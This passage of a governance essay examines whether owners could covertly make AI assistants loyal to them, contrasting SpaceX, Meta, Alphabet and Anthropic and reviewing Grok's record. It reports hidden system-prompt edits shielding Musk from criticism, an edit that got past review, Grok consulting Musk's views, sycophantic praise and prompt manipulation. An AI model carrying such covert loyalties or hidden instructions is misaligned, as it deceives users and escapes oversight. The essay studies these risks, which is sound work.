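SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas law allows a listed company to require a minimum shareholding for derivative suits. SpaceX set the minimum at 3% of its shares, or about 395 million, which shareholders may combine their holdings to reach. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger* gives a market value of roughly $1.85 trillion for SpaceX, so a 3% holding is worth about $55 billion. In the prospectus's ownership table, only Musk and Gracias (through his funds)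 hold more than 3%.

Tesla's history shows how much the minimum shareholding required to sue can matter. A shareholder with nine shares sued over Musk's 2018 pay package and won a ruling that canceled it, though it was later reinstated on appeal. Tesla, a Delaware corporation when that case began, has since moved its incorporation to Texas and restricted such suits to large shareholders.

The 3% rule does not apply to claims that SpaceX's own statements were false, so an investor with a smaller holding can sue directly. But the bylaws prohibit class actions unless the company agrees, so each investor must sue alone, and few could recover enough to pay for the case.

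SpaceX's bylaws send internal disputes to the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial cases, where they are heard without a jury. Press accounts, including Fortune's, often say that investors must arbitrate, but arbitration applies only if another court makes a final ruling that it will not transfer a case to the Business Court. The arbitration would take place in Houston, and the parties would have to file any later court papers about the award under seal as far as the law allows. This secrecy may matter more than the choice of judge to someone trying to expose a covert order.

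The charter also shields directors and officers from paying damages for many mistakes, but not for disloyalty, intentional misconduct or actions that brought them an improper benefit. An order to make Grok favor its owner's private interests could well fall under these exceptions, but it would be hard to find a shareholder with 3% of the company who wants to bring the claim.

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told the Journal that SpaceX was closing "every possible avenue" for shareholders to have influence. For example, to submit a shareholder proposal, an investor must hold $1 million of shares or 3% of the company for at least six months, and must ask the holders of at least 67% of the votes for their support. Everyone except Musk together holds about 18% of the votes, so no investor can do this without asking Musk.

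Texas also limits what shareholders can inspect. A 2025 law excludes most emails and text messages from the corporate records they can demand, and an executive's order would most likely be in such a message. Delaware narrowed its own inspection rights the same year, so the two states differ less than they used to.

### Meta and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with a much smaller stake than Musk has in SpaceX. Company filings from 2025 show that he held between 13% and 14% of the shares and about 61% of the votes. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had about 52% of the votes with roughly a tenth of the equity. The Meta and Alphabet columns below describe the companies as of 2025.

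| | SpaceX | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' votes | About 82% | About 61% | About 52% together |
| Founders' equity | About 46% | 13–14% | Roughly 10% |
| Chief executive | Musk | Zuckerberg | Sundar Pichai |
| Chair | Musk | Zuckerberg | John Hennessy, an independent director |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | Class B holders, in practice Musk | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree |
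| Independent committees | Audit; exempt from the rest | Audit, compensation and nominating, privacy | Audit, compensation, nominating |

If exposure of a hidden loyalty cut each company's value by $100 billion, Musk would lose about $46 billion on his SpaceX shares and Zuckerberg about $13.5 billion on his Meta shares. By this measure, the founder with the most votes also has the strongest financial reason for restraint. But the measure covers only the company's shares. A founder may care more about political influence or the success of another business, and both men would still be rich after such a loss.

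Meta's board could dismiss Zuckerberg if a majority of directors were willing to lose their seats afterward. SpaceX's charter removes that possibility. Meta's outside shareholders have little say. In 2019, about two thirds of their votes supported an independent chair, but the proposal failed.

Meta also has a check imposed by a regulator. After investigating how the company handled personal data, the Federal Trade Commission obtained a settlement in 2019 that required Meta to create an independent privacy committee on its board and keep it informed. An independent nominating committee chooses the privacy committee's members, and only a supermajority can remove them. The settlement also requires outside assessments of the privacy program and regular certifications from the chief executive. Meta's share structure would not prevent a similar order about model training. The existing committee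 deals with privacy, however, so it might never hear about a slanted answer that involved no misuse of personal data.

At Meta, management holds the power to stop a training run or a release. It reports to a chief executive who could be removed only by a board willing to defy them. Staff can sell their vested shares and leave, but they have less reason than Alphabet's staff to expect a report to the board to change who is in charge.

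Alphabet differs because Pichai does not control the votes. If he ordered that a model be made secretly loyal to him, Page and Brin would have the power and the motive to remove him, and the board could dismiss him without waiting for them. An engineer who discovered the order could report it to people able to remove him. Because the chair is independent, Pichai also does not have sole control of the agenda when directors discuss his conduct.

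The separation between voting control and the chief executive's job offers much less protection against an order from the founders. They would need Pichai or someone below him to carry it out, which adds at least one person who could refuse or report it. But the founders can replace the board Pichai serves, so his refusal might only delay the order. Brin has also worked closely with the teams that build Gemini, Google's main AI model, so he could ask an engineer directly. The engineer might find it hard to tell whether Brin was giving an opinion or an instruction.

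The more useful check may be that Alphabet has two founders, neither of whom holds a majority of the votes alone. If Brin gave a covert order and Page objected, Page could remove Brin from the board with the support of about half of the public's votes. No comparable coalition exists at SpaceX or Meta. This check fails if both founders support the order, or if the one who would object never learns of it.

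An order that serves the company as a whole is even harder to stop. If Google's assistant slanted its answers about a lawsuit against Google, Pichai, Page and Brin would all benefit, at least until somebody exposed it. Having one person run the company while others control the votes helps when their interests differ, but in this case their interests might be the same.

In 2024, Alphabet shareholders voted on a proposal that the company amend the charter of its audit and compliance committee to make the committee responsible for overseeing the company's AI activities and management's implementation of its AI principles. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed. The amendment would have settled which directors had to ask about AI, but guaranteeing that management told them about a particular training decision would have required a more specific duty to report.

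### Does founder control protect safety?

Founders often defend their high-vote shares as protection against impatient investors. An AI company may need to spend money on safety tests that bring in no revenue, or delay a profitable model. If shareholders object, a chief executive they can dismiss might give in, while a founder with a majority of the votes can ignore them. Musk has made a version of this argument, saying he feared that without more control over Tesla, activist investors might take over the company as it built out its AI. He testified in his suit against OpenAI that he wanted that control to prevent an outcome like that of *The Terminator*.

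Evidence supports the claim about long-term spending. Meta's virtual and augmented reality division lost more than $60 billion between 2020 and 2025, and Zuckerberg kept funding it despite investors' complaints. Few chief executives without a voting majority could have done that, whether or not the spending was wise.

Evidence on whether companies with several share classes earn better returns is mixed. A Reuters explainer published by CNA cites a 2024 study which found that such companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, did better than the others over five and ten years. It also cites a paper from the European Corporate Governance Institute which found that these companies lost their early valuation advantage and traded at a discount about seven to nine years after going public. That pattern is consistent with a founder's judgment becoming less valuable over time,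 or with the company simply maturing. Both studies measure shareholders' gains, so they provide little evidence about safety spending and none about whether a product misled its users.

A direct test of the safety argument would need a case in which a founder's votes defeated investors who demanded less safety work or a faster release. Even such a case would show only that this founder wanted safety. The founder could use the same votes to defeat a proposal to investigate why the assistant praises its owner. Founder control protects whatever the founder prefers, so outsiders who welcome the protection are relying on the founder's character. Bebchuk and his coauthor Kobi Kastiel argue that even if Musk is now by far the best person to run SpaceX, that might not always be true.

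Tian (2026), in a commentary with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld titled *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, offers a better defense of high-vote shares than an appeal to the founder's vision. Critics of these shares often cite Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, whose 1932 book warned about the separation of ownership from control. Tian and Sonnenfeld reply that Berle and Means worried about companies with millions of small shareholders, where a hired manager who owned no stock could run the business as if it were his own. A controlling shareholder provides the missing oversight, because someone with a large stake is watching the manager.

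The argument that controlling shareholders can monitor managers works well for Alphabet, where Page and Brin can watch Pichai, but badly for SpaceX and Meta, where the controlling shareholder is also the manager. Musk may watch everyone who works for him, which would help against a covert order from a subordinate, but his control doesn't give anyone the job of watching him.

Tian and Sonnenfeld are nevertheless right that dispersed shareholders are poor monitors. If a $1 million investigation would uncover a hidden loyalty and save a company's shareholders $200 million, an investor with 0.1% of the shares would gain $200,000 but pay the full $1 million, so it makes sense to leave the work to someone else. Only an investor with more than 0.5% would gain more than the investigation cost, and that investor would first have to suspect something. Shareholders usually see accounts and public statements,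 which would look the same whether or not the assistant was fair about a lawsuit. Some might also prefer not to know about a slant that increased profits.

Equal votes therefore do little to uncover a covert order. They matter more once an employee, a journalist or an outside tester has exposed it, because shareholders can then remove the directors who protected the person responsible. On a Tesla earnings call in July 2025, Musk said he wanted enough control to keep the company on a good course, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

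Tesla has a single class of shares, and Musk has about a fifth of its votes. In October 2026, he said that the boards of SpaceX and Tesla had each formed a committee to study a merger. The companies have not agreed on terms. According to International Business Times UK, Barclays analysts estimate that if SpaceX acquired Tesla, Musk would own about 37% of the combined company and have about 56% of its votes. Tesla's other shareholders can outvote him today, but they would lose that power in the combined company.

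## Grok: what the record shows about an owner's influence

Outsiders have unusually good evidence about whether Musk has used his power over Grok. Grok posts many of its answers publicly on X, Musk often comments on the ones he dislikes, and xAI has published system prompts since May 2025.

In 2025 Musk complained about particular answers, xAI changed Grok's instructions, and many answers moved toward his views. According to xAI, an employee also instructed Grok to ignore criticism of Musk and did not tell users. But no published evidence shows that Musk ordered a change to Grok and told staff to hide it.

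A model can give answers that favor its owner even if nobody ordered it to. An employee may have guessed what the owner would like, or the model may have learned to defer to him without anyone intending it. The user sees the same answer in each case, but the remedies differ. A board can forbid such orders and a second reviewer can catch an employee's guess, but only tests of the model will reveal unintended deference.

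### Two edits that xAI disowned

In February 2025 an X user, Wyatt Walls, posted screenshots of Grok 3's system prompt. VentureBeat reported that one line directed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the line was real. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee who had come from OpenAI added it without asking anyone, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out. According to eWeek, he also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and "thought it would help", that code reviewers had missed the change, and that Musk was not involved.

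This is the Grok episode closest to a secret loyalty. Somebody wrote an instruction that protected a named person, and the public learned of it only because a user posted the prompt. Babuschkin said that xAI kept its prompts open, but The Decoder (2025) reported that this prompt also included an instruction not to display it. Babuschkin called that instruction a precaution against the prompt appearing in answers by accident.

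If Babuschkin's account is right, the loyalty came from an employee's guess about what would please Musk. Babuschkin had an interest in clearing Musk, and xAI did not publish the internal messages that would show whether the account is true. It is still plausible, because Musk argues with his critics in public, and an employee could infer from that what might please him without being given an order.

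On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then wrote a long passage about attacks on white South Africans, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. The replies continued for several hours. Platformer reported that many of the replies then disappeared and that xAI took more than a day to comment.

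xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported, and it promised new checks. It did not say who, Cheddar noted.

Musk had earlier accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", so the edit matched something he believed. That doesn't show who was responsible, since either Musk or an employee hoping to please or embarrass him could have asked for it. Grok generated a reply to a user saying that its creators at xAI had instructed it to raise the subject. Language models often produce made-up explanations for their own behavior, so the reply is weak evidence, although xAI did confirm that an instruction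 existed.

In February the reviewers missed a bad edit, and in May somebody bypassed them. Stricter review would help prevent both kinds of failure, but it wouldn't stop a chief executive who can tell the reviewers to approve his edit.

### Musk's public corrections

Musk's part in the changes of mid-2025 is much easier to see. In June, Grok answered a question about political violence by writing that right-wing attacks had been more lethal. Gizmodo reported that Musk accused it of repeating the established media and said he was working on the problem. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI added an instruction that Grok should not avoid "politically incorrect" claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes another new instruction, which told Grok to assume that viewpoints from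 the media are biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction.

On July 10 Musk objected to another answer, in which Grok had named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning," he wrote, the Latin Times reported. According to WUSF (2025), Grok then answered the same question with "low fertility rates", one of Musk's long-standing concerns.

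This sequence is the best evidence that Musk directly influences what Grok tells people. He objected to a specific answer, promised to change it, and the answer changed to one he agrees with. It doesn't prove that he gave a covert order, because he announced the correction on X and xAI was already publishing its prompts by then. But someone who asked Grok about threats to civilization without following his posts would not have known that he had promised to change the answer.

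To test how much xAI's instructions had shifted Grok's answers, The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts xAI had used at different dates. According to FlowingData's (2025) summary, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right by July 11 on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. The answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

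The test was small. With 41 questions, more than half means at least 21 and a third means about 14, and models can answer the same question differently on different days. But the reporters also tried a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. It gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, which suggests that the prompts caused much of the slant. The movement to the left also suggests that a few lines of text were a crude way to make Grok more conservative across the board, if that was xAI's aim.

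### Searches for Musk's opinions, and praise for Musk

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. The new model displayed its searches while it worked, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt, when he asked for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with documenting the behavior first, although Willison traces the discovery through Howard to other X users. In Howard's test of a question about the conflict, 54 of Grok's 64 citations referred to Musk's views. AFP found the behavior less general. In its tests, which SpaceDaily also carried, Grok mentioned Musk for certain questions and left him out of most answers.

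The system prompt did not mention Musk. Willison suggested that Grok "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later. It said that when a user asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt, which Willison reproduced, requiring Grok to rely on independent analysis instead. On July 15, xAI said the searches had stopped. According to The Decoder, xAI also wrote in a comment in the prompt that it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

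Kwon and colleagues support their warning about secret loyalties with the example of a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4. But if xAI's explanation is right, Grok's searches for that person's views were not covert model behavior, because nobody deliberately made the model run them.

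Outsiders can't confirm xAI's explanation, since post-training that rewarded agreement with Musk could produce the same searches. They could partly test it by changing the prompt to tell the model that a different company had built it. If the model stopped searching for Musk's posts, that would support xAI's explanation, while continued searches would give more reason to suspect the training.

In November 2025, Grok praised Musk effusively for a day or two. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported that it called him the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness" and ranked him above LeBron James for fitness and Albert Einstein for intelligence. xAI appeared to be deleting the posts. Musk said users had manipulated Grok with "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to draw out answers its developers did not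 want.

Users can manipulate Grok's answers. In August 2026 some of them used the biographies on their X profiles to make Grok post an obscene false claim about Musk, according to International Business Times UK. But The Daily Beast pointed out that many of the questions in November were open-ended, and manipulation explains those answers poorly. Grok might have given them because it had learned to favor its owner, or because of a clumsy instruction to be fairer to him. The praise mostly made Musk look ridiculous, and there is no evidence that he ordered it.

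### What later tests found

By early 2026 Musk and xAI were advertising Grok's slant. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* reported that Musk boasted Grok 4.20 was the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" about whether America is on stolen land, and that an xAI spokesperson called it the only "non-woke" AI. But customers could not learn from such advertising how Grok's answers vary between users.

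Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, measured that variation. Scripted users revealed their politics to six AI assistants in small talk, then asked for the assistants' views. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok, Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, with 50 conversations for each type of user. An AI judge scored each answer about abortion from 0 (most opposed) to 10.

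When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with whoever was asking. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 no longer did this for liberals, who got averages between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still gave strong conservatives an average of 0.83. This change would not have shown up in a single average for each release, which is 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3 if refusals count as a neutral 5.

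Timoneda notes that the change fits Musk's public statements, but that outsiders cannot observe whether xAI intended it. The comparison is also weakened by how rarely Grok 3 took a position, which it did only twice with strong conservatives. Uneven treatment is also common among assistants. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, a pattern that doesn't match any obvious wish of Anthropic's leaders.

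An October 2026 study by Convovo and Cornell professor Tapan Parikh asked Grok to choose candidates in nearly 500 American races. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of them, while OpenAI's GPT leaned Democratic, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. Much of the slant therefore seems to depend on what Grok finds when it searches, including conservative sources.

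These studies measure agreement with Musk's politics, which is different from service to his interests. The tests that looked for favoritism toward his interests did not find it. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by the AI-testing software company Promptfoo, compared Grok 4 with three rivals in July 2025 and found it harsher on Musk's companies than the rivals were.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, looked for favors to politicians whom Musk had supported. They compared biographies on Wikipedia with those on Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. A program scored how conservative the author of each sentence seemed. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans and about half of Democrats had a more conservative-sounding biography on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Among politicians with voting records in Congress, the most liberal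 had biographies that sounded further left on Grokipedia and the most conservative had ones that sounded further right, roughly as if each politician's supporters had written them.

Musk's political action committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 of the Republicans. Their biographies moved to the right by 0.172 on the study's scale, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference of 0.016 could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.039 to 0.072. Slight favoritism toward the 27 is still possible, but the result rules out an effect larger than half of the other group's shift.

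### An alleged order at Twitter

The most detailed allegation that Musk directly ordered a system to favor him concerns Twitter, which he bought in October 2022. Casey Newton and Zoë Schiffer reported in Platformer in February 2023 that he was angry because a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl had reached more people than his own. In their account, Musk's cousin James messaged engineers in the middle of the night, Musk threatened to fire engineers, and about 80 people worked on the problem. Newton and Schiffer reported that the engineers changed the ranking system to boost Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000.

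Users noticed almost at once that Musk's posts were filling their feeds. Musk denied that Twitter had boosted his posts above normal levels and blamed a disgruntled employee for the story. When Twitter published part of its recommendation code the next month, readers found a label that marked posts by Musk. Staff said they used it only to collect statistics, and they removed it. The label shows that Twitter tracked his posts separately, but not that it promoted them.

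If the report is accurate, the staff obeyed the order and somebody later disclosed it, which is unsurprising when about 80 people knew of it. Ranking posts is a different task from answering questions, but the allegation matters for Grok because it describes the same owner giving the kind of order that nobody has documented at xAI.

Musk was Twitter's sole director at the time, so the engineers had no board to appeal to. He also founded, ran and controlled xAI, which had given up its status as a public-benefit corporation before the first Grok episode. xAI merged with X (formerly Twitter) in March 2025, and SpaceX, where Musk holds most of the votes, acquired xAI in February 2026. He was therefore chief executive and controlling shareholder throughout.

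xAI's explanations of the 2025 episodes mention employees, reviewers and software, but no director or committee. A private company does not have to disclose what its board does, so directors may have stepped in without the public learning of it.

Lawsuits could reveal more about who decides how Grok behaves. New Mexico has sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children and that warnings from staff went unheeded. These claims are unproven and do not concern loyalty to Musk, but the court could require the companies to produce messages about who makes decisions on Grok's behavior.

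### What the published prompts reveal

After the South Africa episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could review every change, IT-Online reported. GitHub keeps dated versions, so outsiders can see when an instruction appeared and rerun the old text, as the Times did. Researchers can also use a published prompt for comparison. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting ideological bias in language models, uses Grok 4's prompt as its neutral baseline. That prompt allows Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and pursue a non-partisan one.

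Outsiders still have to trust that the published text is complete. The Convovo study also found extra instructions, invisible to users, in some of Grok's requests, according to Begeek. They may be harmless, since a company might add the date or the user's location this way. But someone who wanted to repeat the February 2025 edit could put it in these hidden instructions and leave the public file unchanged.

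Even a complete set of prompts would not show how xAI trained Grok. The company could train Grok to open every answer about a lawsuit with the company's defense, then publish a genuine prompt containing an instruction to be balanced. Readers of Grok 4's prompt would likewise not have learned that it searched for Musk's views, because the prompt did not name him, though there was no sign of bad intent. Most of what the public knows about Grok's training comes from people who worked on it. For example, Business Insider reported in February 2025, based on internal documents and interviews with workers, that xAI taught the people who rate Grok's answers to watch for "woke ideology".

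### Why Grok's record is hard to generalize

Grok's failures became public because they were easy to notice. Many happened on a social network, in front of people eager to catch Musk interfering, and some were absurd. A slant that appeared only in private conversations about one lawsuit would have attracted much less attention.

The record also covers only one company, whose owner is unusually outspoken. It can't show that founder control makes such episodes more likely, because no comparable record exists for Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI or Anthropic. Their executives may never have tried anything similar, or may have done it more carefully. Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly missed loyalties they were looking for, so a lack of scandals at other companies is weak evidence that their assistants have no hidden loyalties.

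## A public-benefit corporation with a safety trust: Anthropic

No publicly known episode at Anthropic resembles Grok's, so the evidence about its executives comes mostly from documents that set out their powers. Those documents are detailed because the company had to tell investors who controls it before listing its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026.

Two bodies share control of Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders, acting through an entity called Founder LLC, cast 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is one of the co-founders. He cannot control the shareholder vote or the board alone, whereas Musk and Zuckerberg each control both at their companies.

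### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds details about who holds them.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters | Yes |
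| T | The trust, which has one share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which has one share | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

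The number of votes carried by the Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1% of the total, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. The high-vote shares at SpaceX and Meta carry a fixed number of votes instead. If Anthropic's Class A shares carry 10 billion votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion, and it gains about another billion whenever Anthropic issues a billion more Class A shares. The founders therefore can't lose control through new share issues. Lichtenberg reports that each founder could also give away 98% of their own shares and keep a say in how Founder LLC votes.

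Anthropic's founders own a much smaller share of the company than Musk does of SpaceX. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some stock options, or about 1.7 billion in total. That is roughly 10% of the company, based on Lichtenberg's report that the Public Benefit Fund's 847 million shares are about 5%. If exposure of a hidden loyalty cut Anthropic's value by $100 billion, Amodei would lose about $1.4 billion, while Musk would lose $46 billion from the same drop at SpaceX. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and after doing so, Amodei would lose less than $300 million. By this measure, he has a weaker financial reason than Musk to avoid a scandal, but he also has less to gain from an order that raises profits.

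The founders' Class F share was added late. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares Anthropic's successive drafts and finds no such share in the first confidential one. Before the share sale, preferred stockholders elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Now the founders can decide who fills that seat too. The change removed the only director whom neither the founders nor the trust had chosen, and who might have had her own reasons to ask awkward questions.

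Amazon and Google cannot use their Class N shares to influence the choice of directors, but they have leverage as suppliers. The newsletter thezvi quotes Wall Street Journal figures that put Anthropic's planned spending on cloud computing at $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. A supplier that wanted Claude to speak well of its products would have more influence in contract negotiations than as a shareholder.

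### Dismissing the chief executive

The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the prospectus gives the trust power only over the directors it elects, and they would have to dismiss him. Under Delaware's default rule, a board acts by a majority of the directors present, if a majority of all directors attend. A company's charter or bylaws can require more.

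The founders' three seats will probably go to people who support the chief executive. Two of the seats belong to Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board. The table is based on the default rule and on the assumption that every trust-elected director votes to dismiss Amodei while all the others back him.

| Situation | Vote | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| All seven directors vote | 4–3 | Dismissed |
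| All seats full, but Amodei does not take part | 4–2 | Dismissed |
| One trust seat empty | 3–3 | Motion fails |
| One trust seat empty, and Amodei does not take part | 3–2 | Dismissed |

A single dissenter among the trust's directors would keep the chief executive in office in every row. The case with an empty seat has occurred. The loops post reports that Jay Kreps resigned as a director in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by October 7, which left three trust-elected directors and three others. The charter in force at that time let the chief executive break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He would have an obvious conflict in a vote on his own dismissal. But if the board split three to three on whether to open an inquiry into what the company was training, he could cast the deciding vote unless somebody established that the inquiry concerned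 him personally.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, adds that one of the trust's four seats is "trickier" than the rest. If special terms give anyone else a say over that seat, the trust can freely choose only three directors, the same number as the founders.

The trust can remove and replace a reluctant director, but this takes time, and the trustees must first learn that something is wrong. Still, directors who oppose Amodei would be in a much stronger position than their counterparts at Meta. The Class F share doesn't count in the election or removal of trust-elected directors, so Amodei and his co-founders could not retaliate by voting them out.

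### Seven founders, one vote each

Dario Amodei cannot cast the Class F votes alone. The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote, and a majority directs the share, so Dario Amodei needs three other members to vote with him. Libnanews reports that some decisions need a higher threshold.

That number falls as founders leave. He would need two allies in a group of five but only one in a group of three, where he and his sister could direct 50.1% of the votes by themselves. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report, lists quitting, dying, selling too many shares, and removal for "cause" as the ways a founder can lose membership. A chief executive who drove a fellow founder to quit could therefore change who votes.

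If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the votes of Class A holders. For example, if the founders split evenly on a proposal that Class A holders support by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40, and the proposal passes as it would if the share did not exist. A serious quarrel among the founders would therefore give public investors real influence, which SpaceX's investors could get only if Musk lost or gave up control.

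Four founders who turned against Amodei could vote him off the board when his term ended, if not sooner. To remove him as chief executive, they would need the vote of at least one director elected by the trust, because the founders choose only three of the seven directors.

The founders may be better placed than any trustee to notice a covert order. Brown is the chief compute officer, and Olah leads research. They could understand a suspicious training run and could vote against the person responsible. But the seven founders left OpenAI together and have stayed together since. People with that much shared history are unlikely to act as independent checks, and a colleague who trusts Amodei completely might accept an innocent explanation that a stranger would question.

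### Can anyone overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz draws a stronger conclusion from the filing, that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they "can overrule" the trust. If so, the trust keeps its majority only as long as the chief executive's employees and co-founders tolerate it.

The founders could not do this with the Class F share alone, since its 50.1% applies to general matters and not to the trust's directors. Delaware law also protects the trust, which holds the only Class T share, because the holders of a class must separately approve any charter amendment that would harm that class's special rights. According to the loops post, the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 required the consent of both the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders to turn the Class T share into ordinary stock, and no provision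 let other shareholders override the trust.

Any override without the trust's consent would therefore need a new charter provision or a rule in the agreement that created the trust. Anthropic described such a rule when it announced the trust in 2023, saying that, as a failsafe, sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. It did not give the percentages.

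The Class E shares would fit such an arrangement, since their votes might be the employees' part of a supermajority. They carry votes only on limited matters and expire when the Class F share does. Mowshowitz reports that employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. His reading is plausible on this evidence, but Anthropic's summary of the five share classes doesn't establish it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changing the structure takes substantial agreement among several parties, which is consistent with either an override by founders and employees or a requirement that the trust consent.

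An override would be a poor way to keep an order secret, because an executive could hardly ask Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees to vote against the trust without explaining why. An override would be more useful after the order was exposed, if a popular chief executive could persuade staff that the trustees had overreacted. Employees would then be protecting the person the trust wanted to investigate, and those who had pledged the most shares would have the most votes.

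The founders' power to elect directors can end before the trust's does. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A holders then elect the three directors the founders used to choose, and the trust still elects the majority. Directors also serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. Investors might then need up to three years to replace the directors they elect.

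The trust has no expiration date, but Anthropic has planned for someone else acquiring the Class T share. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. Those provisions would be a weaker check than the present trustees are, because the new owner could choose the directors who interpret them.

### Choosing the trustees

In late October 2026, four of the trust's five seats were filled: by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined that month. Anthropic has said that the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Amodei therefore cannot remove a critic by declining to reappoint them, though a majority of the other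 trustees presumably could.

Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told him the founders' involvement might preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Frazier called reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

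This objection has lost some force with time. Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only Shah still serves. The other current trustees joined later, under a system in which trustees choose new trustees. But a group that picks its own members tends to pick people it finds agreeable, and the founders chose the first trustees, so some connection to the founders remains.

Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This is a serious weakness if the danger is a model escaping human control. It may matter less for a covert order, which is partly a problem of executives abusing their position. A former central banker knows how officials hide inconvenient facts, even if he can't read a training log. The trustees would still need technical help to judge whether an odd dataset was a mistake or a hidden instruction.

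### What reaches the trust and the board

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* ("Who really has a say at Anthropic before the IPO", 2026) calls the trust opaque, notes that Anthropic had not disclosed the trust's rules, and says the trust can block important decisions. The Swiss magazine Bilanz carried this Wall Street Journal article four days before Anthropic published its filing.

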